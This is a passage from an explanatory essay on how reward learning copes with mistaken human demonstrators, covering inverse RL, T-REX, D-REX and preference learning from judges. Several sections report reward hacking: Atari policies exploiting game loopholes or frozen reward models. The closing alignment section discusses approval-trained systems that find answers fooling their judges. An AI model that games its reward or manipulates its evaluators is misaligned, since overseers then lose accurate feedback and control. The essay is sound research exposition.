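4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection, and return to step 2.

When the algorithm stops, some mixture of the collected policies has feature totals within ε of the demonstrator's. It follows that for any weights w of length at most 1,

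|w · μ(mixture) − w · μ(demonstrator)| ≤ ε.

The mixture therefore performs about as well as the demonstrator on the true reward, even though nobody knows that reward and the weights from step 2 may be wrong.

Abbeel and Ng assume only that the demonstrator is trying to get a high reward, "without necessarily succeeding". They still trust the demonstrator, because their algorithm is designed to match the demonstrator's feature totals. If the features are "cup standing" and "cup broken", and the demonstrator breaks one cup in five, a mixture of policies that matches those totals also breaks one in five. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano concludes that this framework never performs better than the expert and that it reproduces every quirk the features can measure. That is true of the mixture, to within the algorithm's error tolerance ε. Abbeel and Ng also offer a variant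 in which the designer tests the policies the algorithm has collected and picks an acceptable one. The chosen policy could outperform the demonstrator, but only because a person has judged it.

### Better actions are more likely

The model that mostly replaced these methods allows for mistakes. It assumes that people choose better actions more often, but not always:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b)),

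where the sum runs over all available actions b. Q(s, a) is the total reward the person could expect after taking action a and acting perfectly from then on. The rationality parameter β sets how reliable the person is. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best action. Researchers call such a person noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational after the physicist whose formula has the same shape.

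The system then infers the reward using Bayes' rule, as *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes. It gives each possible reward a starting probability, multiplies it by the probability of the observed choice under that reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose a cup could belong on the upper shelf (goal A) or the lower shelf (goal B), and the system starts with 50% on each. At each step the arm can move up or down. Moving towards the right shelf is worth 2 more than moving away from it, and β is 1. A person with goal A then moves up with probability

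e² / (e² + 1) ≈ 0.88,

and a person with goal B moves up with probability 0.12. After one upward movement, the system puts 88% on the upper shelf.

Now suppose the person wants the cup on the lower shelf, but has put cups on the upper shelf for years and moves the arm up three times before noticing. Each movement multiplies the odds in favour of the upper shelf by e², so after three they are e⁶, or about 403 to 1. The system then assigns the wrong goal a probability above 99%. The person could correct this in a few words, but the procedure doesn't include asking them.

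Random slips distort the inference much less than habit does. With these numbers, the model gives a wrong movement a probability of about 12%. If the person slips twice in 20 movements and makes the other 18 correctly, the odds in favour of the right shelf are e³², or many trillions to one. Habit causes more trouble because the formula treats every movement as a separate choice with its own chance of error, so three movements that came from one habit count as three pieces of evidence.

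The same recording can support a different conclusion under a different behavioural model. Suppose the designer allows a 30% chance that the person is acting purely from habit and would move up whatever the goal. Three upward movements then have a probability of about 0.78 under goal A and 0.30 under goal B, and the system assigns a 72% probability to goal A, the upper shelf. This still favours the wrong goal, but it leaves enough uncertainty to justify waiting for more evidence. The designer had to know about the habit beforehand to include it in the model.

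The ice-cream recordings described earlier have the same problem, because the controller probably led people to move the arm in one direction at a time. If the reward can depend on how the arm moves, a noisy-rational model will tend to infer that people dislike diagonal movement. Similarly, if most people writing summaries copy the article's opening sentence, the model will tend to infer that a good summary includes that sentence.

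Mistakes can also come from options a person never considered. Freedman and colleagues describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging keeps them from noticing a cheaper, larger packet. A system that assumes the shopper saw both will infer a liking for flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. In randomised tests on small simulated grids, the median loss was zero for every type of wrong assumption about the available options. The average loss was much higher for one type, in which the best option was missing from the person's real choices and the assumed choices only partly overlapped with the real ones. In the worst cases, the system moved towards the opposite of the true reward.

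*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a system could infer the wrong goal because it assumes the wrong kind of human error. A student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student underestimated the work. A system that assumes the student overvalues immediate rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so the student can write it again.

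### Why simplicity can't separate goals from biases

Some uncertainty about the reward is harmless. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even with the right behavioural model, behaviour determines the reward only up to a "potential", which in effect adds a bonus for entering a situation and subtracts it on leaving. The potential doesn't change which policy is best in the environment where the demonstrations took place.

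Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a more serious uncertainty. They split a person into a reward, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour. The natural hope is to choose the simplest pair of planner and reward that explains it. Their argument against this has five steps:

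1. Any reward can explain any behaviour. For every reward there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed policy anyway. More observation doesn't help, because the argument already grants the observer perfect knowledge of the policy.
2. Three absurd pairs therefore fit. The person may want nothing and act automatically. They may want to do exactly what they did at every moment, including dropping the cup. Or they may want to avoid everything they did, and fail as badly as possible.
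3. These pairs are about as simple as an explanation can be. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Any pair that explains the policy also generates it, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each absurd pair adds only a few lines to the policy.
4. The opposite goal is as simple as the correct one. Starting from the correct pair, it takes one short operation to reverse the reward and another to make the planner minimise instead of maximise.
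5. The correct pair is much more complex than the absurd ones. It has to record exactly how strong each bias is, for example why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

A preference for simplicity then favours the absurd explanations over the correct one. The fifth step is only a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that judgements of rationality vary across cultures and people and even with the order of questions, and that nobody has found a simple method despite a long search. If the conjecture is false, the correct pair might be as simple as the absurd ones. Its opposite would still be equally simple, so a preference for simplicity couldn't select the correct pair.

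The results also hold only for "reasonable" programming languages, since someone could invent a language in which the correct pair is a single character. This is a weak objection, because designing that language would require already knowing which pair is correct.

One of the absurd pairs assumes that the person wanted to do exactly what they did, so the inferred reward is 1 for each recorded action and 0 for anything else. A policy trained on this reward copies the demonstrations, so a method meant to improve on copying can end up doing the same thing.

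People infer each other's goals every day and often agree, so they must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as sensible behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They argue that no amount of observed behaviour can supply them, but don't conclude that inferring goals is hopeless. One candidate assumption is that people usually act fairly well by their own standards. This rules out the pair in which the person wants a broken cup and keeps failing to break it. But it favours the pair in which the person intended every slip, because under that reward they acted perfectly. The designer has to rule out the second pair separately, for example by making the reward depend only on where the cup ends up.

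### How far the demonstrator may depart from the model

Designers do make such assumptions, but never get them exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how wrong a behavioural model can be before the inferred reward is wrong too, assuming unlimited data. The weaker of their two standards requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true one, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order. They analysed optimality, the Boltzmann model, and maximal causal entropy, in which people trade reward against keeping their actions unpredictable.

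| Assumed model | Inferred reward has the right best policies | Inferred reward ranks all policies correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Only if the demonstrator fits the model exactly | No guarantee, even with a perfect demonstrator |
| Boltzmann | If the best action is the most likely one in every situation | Only if nothing but β is wrong |
| Maximal causal entropy | Under a condition with no simple description | Only if nothing but the weight on unpredictability is wrong |

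The Boltzmann row applies to the cup example from the previous section, in which most demonstrators acted correctly at each step. If the correct action is also the most common one in every other situation, the policies that maximise the inferred reward are the correct ones. A system that optimises this reward can then act correctly every time, even though its demonstrators don't. This result is not guaranteed when most demonstrators make the same mistake.

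A clone that always takes its most probable action would do equally well in this example. With unlimited data and an unchanged task, then, noisy-rational inference corrects the same minority errors as this simple form of copying. Any advantage must come from needing fewer demonstrations or coping with new situations. But Skalse and Abate also show that none of the standard models can guarantee the right policy once the environment responds differently to actions, for example because the new cup is much heavier. Watching people in several environments may help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that demonstrations from environments with sufficiently different dynamics guarantee transfer to new ones.

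Under these standards, a reward either counts as equivalent to the true one or doesn't. A later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), measures the size of the error on a scale from 0, where the two rewards rank all policies the same way, to 1, where they are opposites. A wrong β still does no harm. But an arbitrarily small mistake about how the environment works, or about how much the person discounts future rewards, can produce an error of about 0.5, which Skalse and Abate describe as very large. Published estimates of human discounting vary widely. Small differences between the person's actual policy and the one the model predicts can produce errors close to 1.

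For example, if one of two options is worth 0.01 more than the other and β is 1, a noisily rational person chooses it 50.25% of the time. If it is worth 0.01 less, they choose it 49.75% of the time. The observed behaviour differs by half a percentage point, but the inferred preferences are opposites. Getting the preference backwards does little harm if the person really is almost indifferent, but it could do a lot if they care a great deal and a clumsy controller makes their choices look random.

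These results concern what a method can guarantee in the worst case, so they don't show that typical errors are this large. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards might remove some of the bad cases, as long as the true reward is still allowed. They recommend examining learned rewards carefully and combining inverse reinforcement learning with other sources of data.

### Learning the biases from data

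Shah and colleagues tried to learn how the demonstrator plans instead of assuming it. They trained a neural network to predict the demonstrator's choices from rewards, then used it to infer the reward that best explained each new demonstration. To avoid the impossibility result, they assumed that the demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also needed one of two other assumptions. One version of the system was given the true reward for 7,000 of 8,000 demonstrations. The other was given none, but started from a network trained to plan optimally, on the assumption that people are not far from optimal.

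The tests of both versions used simulated demonstrators moving through small mazes. Some demonstrators were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some misjudged risk, each with and without Boltzmann noise. Each system's score was the share of the maximum possible reward it would earn by planning with the reward it inferred. The version with known rewards averaged 89.5%, and the version without them 86.4%. With the same kind of network, assuming a Boltzmann demonstrator gave 79.7% and assuming an optimal one gave 67.0%.

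The version with no known rewards needed its starting assumption, and averaged 2.6% without the initial training towards optimal planning. This is close to what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument when a system learns the goal and the biases together and has no way to tell them apart.

The network itself also reduced accuracy a lot. When the demonstrator was optimal, an exact planning calculation that assumed optimality earned 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the learned planner with known rewards. The exact calculation also beat both learned versions for all five biased demonstrators without noise, scoring between 87.5% and 98.9%. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming optimality can work so well because a biased demonstrator who eventually reaches the best square still shows where it is. Bias therefore matters most when it changes where the demonstrator ends up. With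 a purely Boltzmann-noisy demonstrator, however, the exact calculation earned only 8.7%, so in these mazes random noise did more damage than bias, at least to a method that allowed for neither.

### When biased behaviour reveals more

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) asked in *Human irrationality* how much a system could learn about a biased person if it had the right model of the bias. They simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and an illusion of control, by altering different parts of the equation that defines optimal planning. They then gave the system the task of identifying the true reward from a list of candidates. In small random environments, seven of the eight kinds had at least one setting that revealed more about the reward than perfectly rational behaviour did. The exception was a bias modelled on prospect theory, in which losses weigh more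 than gains.

In a driving simulation, for example, a driver who plans well ahead merges between two cars whether or not speed matters much to them, so the merge reveals almost nothing about their preferences. A short-sighted driver reveals more, because they start to overtake by going off the road if they value speed highly and merge if they value it less. With four possible rewards, the observer started with ln 4, or about 1.39, units of uncertainty. Watching the driver with the shortest planning horizon removed 0.70 of those units, while watching the one with the longest removed 0.004.

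When Chan and colleagues assumed Boltzmann noise for demonstrators with other biases, the system could be less accurate than if it had ignored the demonstrations and kept its starting beliefs. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they can't see a larger one further away. Under the Boltzmann model, this choice is evidence that the distant reward isn't much larger.

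The model of the demonstrator's bias doesn't have to be perfect. In many cases, a model with the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still gave much better results than assuming Boltzmann noise, and so did one with the wrong version of short-sightedness. But Chan and colleagues say that learning more from irrational people than from rational ones still requires a precise model. They suggest training people to demonstrate short-sightedly so that robots can learn more from them, but their study used only simulated demonstrators.

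Their finding that a wrong model can be worse than none seems hard to reconcile with the mazes, where assuming optimality often worked well. Part of the difference comes from the scoring. Chan and colleagues mainly measured how much probability the system gave to the true reward, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Shah and colleagues measured how well a system would do by acting on its inference. By that measure, a system can score well despite being badly wrong about the reward, as long as it walks to the right square. For the cup, measuring performance is enough if the robot will only ever use that shelf, but the probability given to the true reward matters more if the robot will use the inferred goal somewhere new.

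### Work since 2025

Recent papers still rely on assumptions about the demonstrator, though some don't try to recover the exact reward. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies settings in which several players respond to one another, and assumes that some of them are at least approximately optimal. It looks for a reward that leads to nearly the same strategic behaviour as the exact one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) takes a "feasible reward set" approach, which keeps a set of possible rewards instead of choosing one.

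Keeping several candidate rewards makes the uncertainty visible, but a developer still can't tell from behaviour alone which one the person meant. The developer needs other information, such as people's rankings of the demonstrations or estimates of each demonstrator's skill.

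## Putting demonstrations before a human judge

People can often recognise a better attempt than they can produce. The operators described earlier, who couldn't keep a plate of tomatoes level using two robot arms, could say at once what had gone wrong. Researchers who start from this observation treat a demonstration as one attempt among others. A judge, meaning anyone who rates, ranks, marks or corrects attempts, can place another attempt above it, even one made by the system being trained.

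Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) argue in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* that imitation is more demanding for people than feedback, because a demonstrator has to know how to perform the task, while a judge only has to assess the outcome. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise counts demonstrations among the most mentally demanding kinds of feedback. Having people judge demonstrations helps only if the judges are right more often than the demonstrators.

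### What a judge can do with a recording

The simplest judgement is to accept or reject a whole recording. This removes demonstrations ruined by a slip or a false belief, such as when the operator overextends the arm and drops the cup. It can also settle an inconsistency between people. If the judge accepts only recordings that pass to the left of an obstacle, the average path no longer runs into it. But small errors remain in successful recordings. In the ice-cream study, a judge who accepted every success would have kept a lot of wasted movement. Rejection can't remove an error that nearly everyone makes, because few recordings would remain, and it doesn't help when nobody has the skill to succeed.

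A judge can instead mark the part that went wrong, such as a jerk of the arm, three seconds of hovering or a sentence with the wrong date. The developer then cuts that part or gives it less weight. This works for slips and hesitation, but the judge has to find the cause, and a loose grip may make a cup fall several seconds later. Cutting a fumble can also cut the recovery that followed. A habit like moving the arm along one axis at a time runs through the whole recording, so cutting it leaves almost nothing to train on. Marking an error also doesn't give the policy an example of what to do instead.

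Ranking recordings from worst to best keeps the poor ones as examples of what to avoid. It can handle any error whose size varies between recordings, including slips, slowness and differences in skill. If operators tilt the cup by 5 to 20 degrees while carrying it, and the judge ranks the steadier recordings higher, a reward trained on that ranking can favour less tilt. A policy that optimises this reward might then hold the cup level, even though no operator did. If every operator tilts the cup by exactly 10 degrees, the ranking contains no information about tilt. Recordings that pass an obstacle on opposite sides can be ranked equally, which leaves the policy free to pick either side.

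When judges compare demonstrations with the system's own attempts, they can choose behaviour that nobody demonstrated. If the arm happens to move diagonally during practice and the judge prefers this to the operators' staircase path, training can remove a habit that all the operators share. The system may also learn to set the cup down more gently than the operators can. It has to find the better attempt by chance first, though, and a real robot may break some cups in the process. Judges also can't remove an error that they share. If they all think a good summary begins with the article's opening sentence, they will keep choosing summaries that do.

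A correction rejects the wrong action and supplies the right one, as when an editor changes 2019 to 2016 or an operator takes over before a robot arm overextends. It can fix a slip, a false belief or even a common habit, provided the person correcting doesn't share it. But a correction is also a small demonstration, so it needs skill, and someone who can see that a plate is tilting may still be unable to level it.

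Developers can turn most of these judgements into comparisons. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) shows how to do this for many kinds of feedback. An improved version ranks above the original, an approved attempt above a disapproved one, and a segment the judge singles out above the other segments of the same attempt. The paper's experiments covered only pairwise choices and demonstrations, so its methods for other kinds of feedback are still proposals.

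### Turning choices into scores

The usual way to learn from comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each recording a score R and predicts the judge's choice:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))).

When a network computes the scores, R(A) is the sum of the rewards it assigns to each moment of recording A. The noisy-rational model from the previous section applies here to a choice between two recordings.

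Let A be a clean demonstration of placing the cup. In B, the gripper closes on air and the operator has to try again. An untrained network might score both at 0, so it predicts each choice with probability 0.5, and its loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. The judge picks A, and training moves the scores apart. Once A is at 1 and B is at −1, the predicted probability of choosing A is

e / (e + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.88,

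and the loss has fallen to about 0.13. If the two recordings are otherwise alike, the network can separate them only by giving less reward to the moments around the failed grasp. The judge never has to mark those moments. With a single pair, the network might instead pick up on a difference in the lighting, so it needs many pairs.

Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. If nine judges in ten choose A, the best-fitting difference is ln 9, or about 2.2. If all ten choose A, the difference grows without limit as the fit improves. Ibarz and colleagues prevent this by assuming that a judge answers at random 10% of the time, which keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%.

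The scores also put recordings on a common scale. Suppose judges prefer A to B 90% of the time, and B to a recording C, in which the cup breaks, 90% of the time. The score differences add up to 2 ln 9, so the model predicts they will prefer A to C about 99% of the time, even if nobody has compared those two.

### T-REX and the best demonstration

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, used this model to train policies that outperform every demonstration they learn from. Their method, T-REX, works as follows:

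1. Someone ranks a small set of demonstrations from worst to best.
2. The computer draws thousands of pairs of short clips from differently ranked demonstrations, and labels the clip from the higher-ranked one as better.
3. A network learns a reward for each situation by predicting these labels with the Bradley-Terry formula.
4. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on that reward.

Twelve demonstrations give only 66 pairs, but cutting them into clips gave 6,000 training pairs for most of the Atari games. Some of the labels marking which clip is better are wrong, because a good recording can contain a bad stretch. In those games, the clip from the better recording never started earlier than the clip from the worse one, which encourages the network to learn a reward that rises with progress. The researchers also blanked out the on-screen score so that the network couldn't read it.

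T-REX looks for a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others. It doesn't assume that they are nearly optimal, so even the best one can score far below what is possible. In the shooting game Space Invaders, one of the screens to which the network gave the most reward showed every alien destroyed, although no demonstration had got that far.

The main tests used recordings of partly trained reinforcement learning agents as demonstrations and ranked them by true score. In MuJoCo, a physics simulator, the task was to move a simulated body as far as possible. With the poorest set of demonstrations for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the best demonstration covered 12.5 units and the T-REX policy covered 46.9. With the best set, the figures were 89.9 and 143.4. For the one-legged Hopper, the best demonstration covered 3.7 and T-REX covered 15.1, close to the 15.9 reached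 by an agent trained on the true reward. T-REX failed on the better set for the four-legged Ant, where it covered 7.3 and the best demonstration covered 54.6.

HalfCheetah also gives an idea of what the network extrapolated. In the poorest demonstrations the body crawled, and the T-REX policy crawled in much the same way, but faster. Those demonstrations varied in speed, so the ranking contained information about speed, but none of them showed a good running gait.

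On Atari, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games and more than doubled its score in four. A form of behaviour cloning did worse than the average demonstration in all eight. One of the four large gains is doubtful evidence that T-REX inferred the demonstrators' intent. In Q*bert, a game about hopping on cubes, the policy scored 32,346 against 800 for the best demonstration, but it did so by repeatedly luring an enemy over the edge. No demonstration contained this trick, and the learned reward predicted true scores poorly in that game. In Hero, a maze game with several objectives, the policy scored zero, while the best demonstration scored 13,235. These scores come from the best of three training runs, so they overstate typical performance.

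The team also tried recordings of novice human players, ranked by game score. T-REX beat the best novice in three of five games, scoring 20,000 points against 4,210 in Video Pinball. It lost in Ms Pacman and in Montezuma's Revenge, where it scored zero against the best novice's 2,600. Both games involve navigating a maze while balancing several aims. In a separate test, crowd workers ranked recordings of the artificial agents. Their choices agreed with the true order only 59% to 88% of the time, depending on the game, yet T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of eight games. No test combined human demonstrations with human rankings, though a developer without a game score would have to rely on both.

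### D-REX and rankings without a judge

One T-REX experiment suggested that a judge might not be necessary. The researchers ranked the MuJoCo demonstrations by when the learning agent had produced them, assuming that later attempts were better, and the results were mostly about as good as with the true ranking. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) then removed the need for a record of a learner improving. Its method, D-REX, clones the demonstrator, makes the clone worse by replacing some of its actions with random ones, and assumes that more random actions mean a worse attempt. On Atari, D-REX generated 20 attempts at each of five noise levels, from 2% to 100% random actions, and T-REX then learned a reward from the 100 ranked attempts.

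The paper also gives a condition under which the trained policy is certain to beat the average demonstration:

J(best) − J(demonstrator) > d + 2e / (1 − γ).

J is the expected total of the true reward, discounted by a factor of γ per step. The largest error in the learned reward in any situation is e. The learned reward is a weighted sum of features, and d is the largest gap between the trained policy and the best possible policy in the total of any one feature. The right-hand side is the most by which the trained policy can fall short of the best possible one, so the trained policy outperforms the demonstrator if the demonstrator falls short by more.

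With γ = 0.99, e = 0.001 and d = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.3. If the best policy earns 1 in total, a demonstrator who averages 0.5 is certain to lose. One who averages 0.8 may still lose, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Poor demonstrators are therefore the easiest to beat. A developer can't check the condition in practice, because d and e depend on the true reward.

Rankings help by making e smaller. The paper proves that a reward can make the expert's policy optimal and still give the same score to a mediocre policy and a terrible one. Ranking the mediocre attempt above the terrible one rules that reward out. Each comparison removes every candidate reward that contradicts it, and if the comparisons cut through the candidates at random, seven would eliminate 99% of them. Real comparisons aren't random, and many overlap. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*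 also uses comparisons as extra constraints that shrink its set of possible rewards.

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that behaviour alone can't reveal what a person wants still applies here, because choosing between two recordings is also behaviour. Using the Bradley-Terry formula means assuming that judges usually choose the better recording. This replaces an assumption about how people plan and move with one about how they choose, which is easier to believe when judges can clearly see the outcome. D-REX has no judge and relies instead on the assumption that the demonstrator's actions are better than random ones.

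D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, again with partly trained agents as demonstrators. The exception was Pong, where it did much worse than the demonstrations. The score rose from 188 to 973 in HalfCheetah and from 1,168 to 2,072 in Hopper, although GAIL, an imitation method that trains a policy to be indistinguishable from the demonstrator, reached 2,700 in Hopper. The very large gain in Q*bert again came from a loophole in the game.

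Artificial noise is a poor substitute for a human judge when demonstrators share a habit. A clone of the ice-cream demonstrators would move the arm along one axis at a time, and adding random actions would gradually break up this pattern. The attempts with the least noise would rank highest and show the habit most clearly, so the learned reward would probably favour it. A person comparing a staircase path with a diagonal one could prefer the diagonal.

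### Ibarz and colleagues on nine games

T-REX needs a judge only once, before the policy starts training. A year earlier, Ibarz and colleagues had kept the judge involved throughout training. A professional game tester recorded three to nine rounds of each of nine Atari games. The system first learned to imitate these recordings, then played for itself. A judge compared pairs of 1.7-second clips of its play, and a reward model learned from the choices. The policy then trained on that reward and produced new clips, and the cycle repeated 500 times. The full schedule used 6,800 comparisons, or about nine hours of a person's time. The judge was a program with access to the true score in most experiments and a human contractor in others.

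The design used the demonstrations in up to three ways. They gave the policy its starting point. They also stayed in its training data, where an extra loss pushed the value of the demonstrator's action above that of every alternative. In some runs, the computer also generated comparisons in which a demonstration clip automatically beat a clip of the system's early play. The judge assessed the system's play but never compared it with a demonstration, so the demonstrations kept a privileged position. The team briefly tried asking for comparisons between two demonstration clips, but this made no difference.

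Adding preferences beat pure imitation in every game except Private Eye, though the advantage disappeared in two other games under some of the schedules with less feedback. Demonstrations helped greatly in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q*bert. The system made no progress from preferences alone in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, because random play almost never reached anything worth preferring. Demonstrations hurt performance in Enduro because the tester played it rather badly. The automatic comparisons helped in three games that are hard to explore, but hurt in Breakout, where the tester never used the strong strategy of tunnelling behind the wall of bricks.

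Gradually switching off the extra loss that favoured the demonstrator's actions improved performance on Enduro but worsened it on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. A developer would therefore want to know how good the demonstrator is before deciding how long to trust them.

The table gives the score of the best demonstration, then the average score of the trained policy. The figures for Ibarz and colleagues are for the simulated judge with the full schedule and automatic comparisons.

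| Game | Ibarz and colleagues | T-REX | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 19,844 → 4,100 | 1,332 → 3,336 | 2,216 → 7,220 |
| Breakout | 79 → 85 | 32 → 221 | 59 → 95 |
| Enduro | 803 → 1,200 | 84 → 587 | 134 → 248 |
| Hero | 99,320 → 35,000 | 13,235 → 0 | – |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 34,900 → 3,000 | – | – |
| Pong | 0 → 19 | −6 → −2 | 14 → −9.5 |
| Private Eye | 74,456 → 52,000 | – | – |
| Q*bert | 99,450 → 14,000 | 800 → 32,346 | 850 → 22,544 |
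| Seaquest | 101,120 → 500 | 600 → 747 | 720 → 801 |
| Space Invaders | – | 600 → 1,033 | 930 → 1,123 |

T-REX and D-REX outperformed their demonstrators more often, but their demonstrators were much weaker. In Beam Rider, all three methods finished far below the expert. Ibarz and colleagues claim superhuman play only in Pong and Enduro. In Seaquest, a submarine game, their policy never learned to come up for air. This was partly because a comparison records which clip is better but not by how much, so the judge's choices didn't convey that rescuing divers is worth far more than shooting enemies.

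In most games, the system did about as well with human judges as with the simulated one. It did better with them in Beam Rider and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Breakout and Pong, the human judges rewarded hitting the ball more than scoring points, so the system could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit on the restart.

Keeping a judge involved also limited reward hacking, in which a policy scores well on the learned reward by doing something nobody wanted. When the team froze a finished reward model and trained a new policy on it, performance collapsed in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because the policy found loopholes and no judge was there to penalise it. T-REX and D-REX both train on frozen rewards, which could be one reason T-REX scored zero in Hero and Montezuma's Revenge, though the T-REX paper attributes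 those scores to poor extrapolation and the complexity of the games.

### What came after the Atari experiments

OpenAI applied a similar sequence of demonstrations, comparisons and reinforcement learning to language models, including InstructGPT. In robotics and games, later work has mostly tried to find better ways to combine demonstrations with comparisons. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises the habit of cloning demonstrations first and adding preferences afterwards, because the separate stages complicate training. It also warns that a 2022 method of training on both at once can pull the reward model in conflicting directions.

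LEOPARD, a method proposed by Brown, Ek and Mullins, trains one reward model on pairwise choices, ranked good demonstrations and failed demonstrations together. With limited feedback, it beat both the 2022 method and the usual two-stage approach in all four simulated environments. But it ranks every good demonstration above all of the system's attempts, current and future, and these rankings are wrong once the system outperforms the demonstrator. The tests wouldn't have exposed this problem, because the demonstrations came from agents trained on the true reward. The team did make an exception to ranking failed demonstrations below the system's attempts, in an environment where early attempts could be just as bad.

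*SPLASH!* (Crowley, Serlin and colleagues, 2025) addresses T-REX's weakness on long tasks, where a judge can't sensibly compare a clip of someone finding a key with a clip of someone fighting a guard. SPLASH therefore compares whole attempts. It ranks them by noise, as D-REX does, but discards any pair in which the supposedly better attempt had a worse score or outcome. This means it needs a judgement of success, which D-REX did not. SPLASH clearly outperformed D-REX at a simulated game of capture the flag, and the team also ran its policies on robot boats in Boston.

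Researchers still use simple pairwise choices. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a person chose between two paths at a time, preferring shorter, smoother ones that stayed well clear of obstacles. In a small test on four scenes, adding a reward learned from these choices to the task's built-in reward shortened the paths and raised the success rate.

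### Imitation or approval in alignment theory

AI alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, have had a similar argument about future assistants. On Arbital, Christiano distinguishes an imitation learner, which takes the action the user would tell it to take, from an approval-directed agent, which takes the action the user would most approve of. The approval-directed agent treats the user's own choice as only one candidate, so it may find an action the user likes better.

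The argument became more specific with iterated amplification, which OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* presents as a way to specify goals "beyond human scale". William_S (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*, describes the imitation version:

1. Experts show how to break a problem into smaller pieces and combine the results, and a model learns to imitate each step.
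2. Many copies of the model work together on a harder problem. This is amplification.
3. A new model learns to imitate what the whole group did. This is distillation.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, with the new model in place of the old one.

In the approval version of distillation, if the task is to summarise a thousand-page report, for example, the new model proposes its own summaries instead of copying the group's. The group scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring summaries more likely.

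The case for imitation is that perfect training would produce the group's own answer, and people can ask whether that answer is safe by thinking about how the group's members behave. Perfect training on approval would produce whatever answer the group rates highest, which might be one that fools the group. In a comment on William_S's post, Wei Dai worried that long training would eventually find an answer that exploits a flaw in the judge, and would then make that answer more and more common.

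A model trained by imitation may be unable to do what the group does, as with Christiano's block-stacking robot, but approval lets it look for a good answer within its own abilities. William_S expects a model to learn faster from approval when the human examples are poor or hard to reproduce exactly, and faster from imitation when they are good, since it then doesn't have to explore. Imitation's results should also be less surprising. William_S suggests combining the two, citing as an example the algorithm Ibarz and colleagues based their policy on.

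William_S also claimed that the two versions become equivalent with unlimited computation. The people being imitated could search through every possible answer and return the one they rate highest, so a perfect imitator would return it too. Dai and Rohin Shah objected that this isn't really imitation. If people search only a few answers because a wider search seems unsafe, an imitator should search only a few too. William_S replied that people could be told to limit their search, but that it might be hard to do so and keep the system capable. The objection seems right about what imitation means, but an imitator is safer than an approval-seeker only if the people it copies limit their search, which also limits what the imitator can do.

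In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano thinks that approval suits weak systems, which are unlikely to fool anyone, and that imitation suits systems strong enough to copy people well. Real systems may be able to manipulate a user but not imitate one. The essay proposes a game for such systems. A person performs the task while trying to look like the machine, the machine tries to look like the person, and an evaluator guesses which is which. If the task is stacking blocks, the person would stack slowly so that the robot can match them. The game doesn't train the machine to achieve an outcome, which should make carefully engineered disasters less likely. But the machine learns only what both can do in the same way, so if the person can only walk and the machine can only crawl, it learns to do neither.

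Researchers have continued to study approval. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a 2018 research agenda, made reward models its main route to alignment. In an interview by Filan (2025), David Lindner of Google DeepMind describes a narrower method called MONA, which trains each action on a person's judgment of whether it is a good idea and gives the system no credit for what happens later. This is meant to remove the incentive for multi-step reward hacking.

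A person can rank two attempts at placing a cup without knowing how to steer the robot arm, because the result is visible. If the supervisor has to approve a plan before anyone carries it out, they must predict the result, and judging the plan may take as much expertise as writing it. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, an essay by a critic of iterated amplification, describes a hypothetical AI system that is designing futuristic nanotechnology and considers a plan whose terms mean nothing to its human supervisor.

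## When demonstrator errors cancel out without a judge

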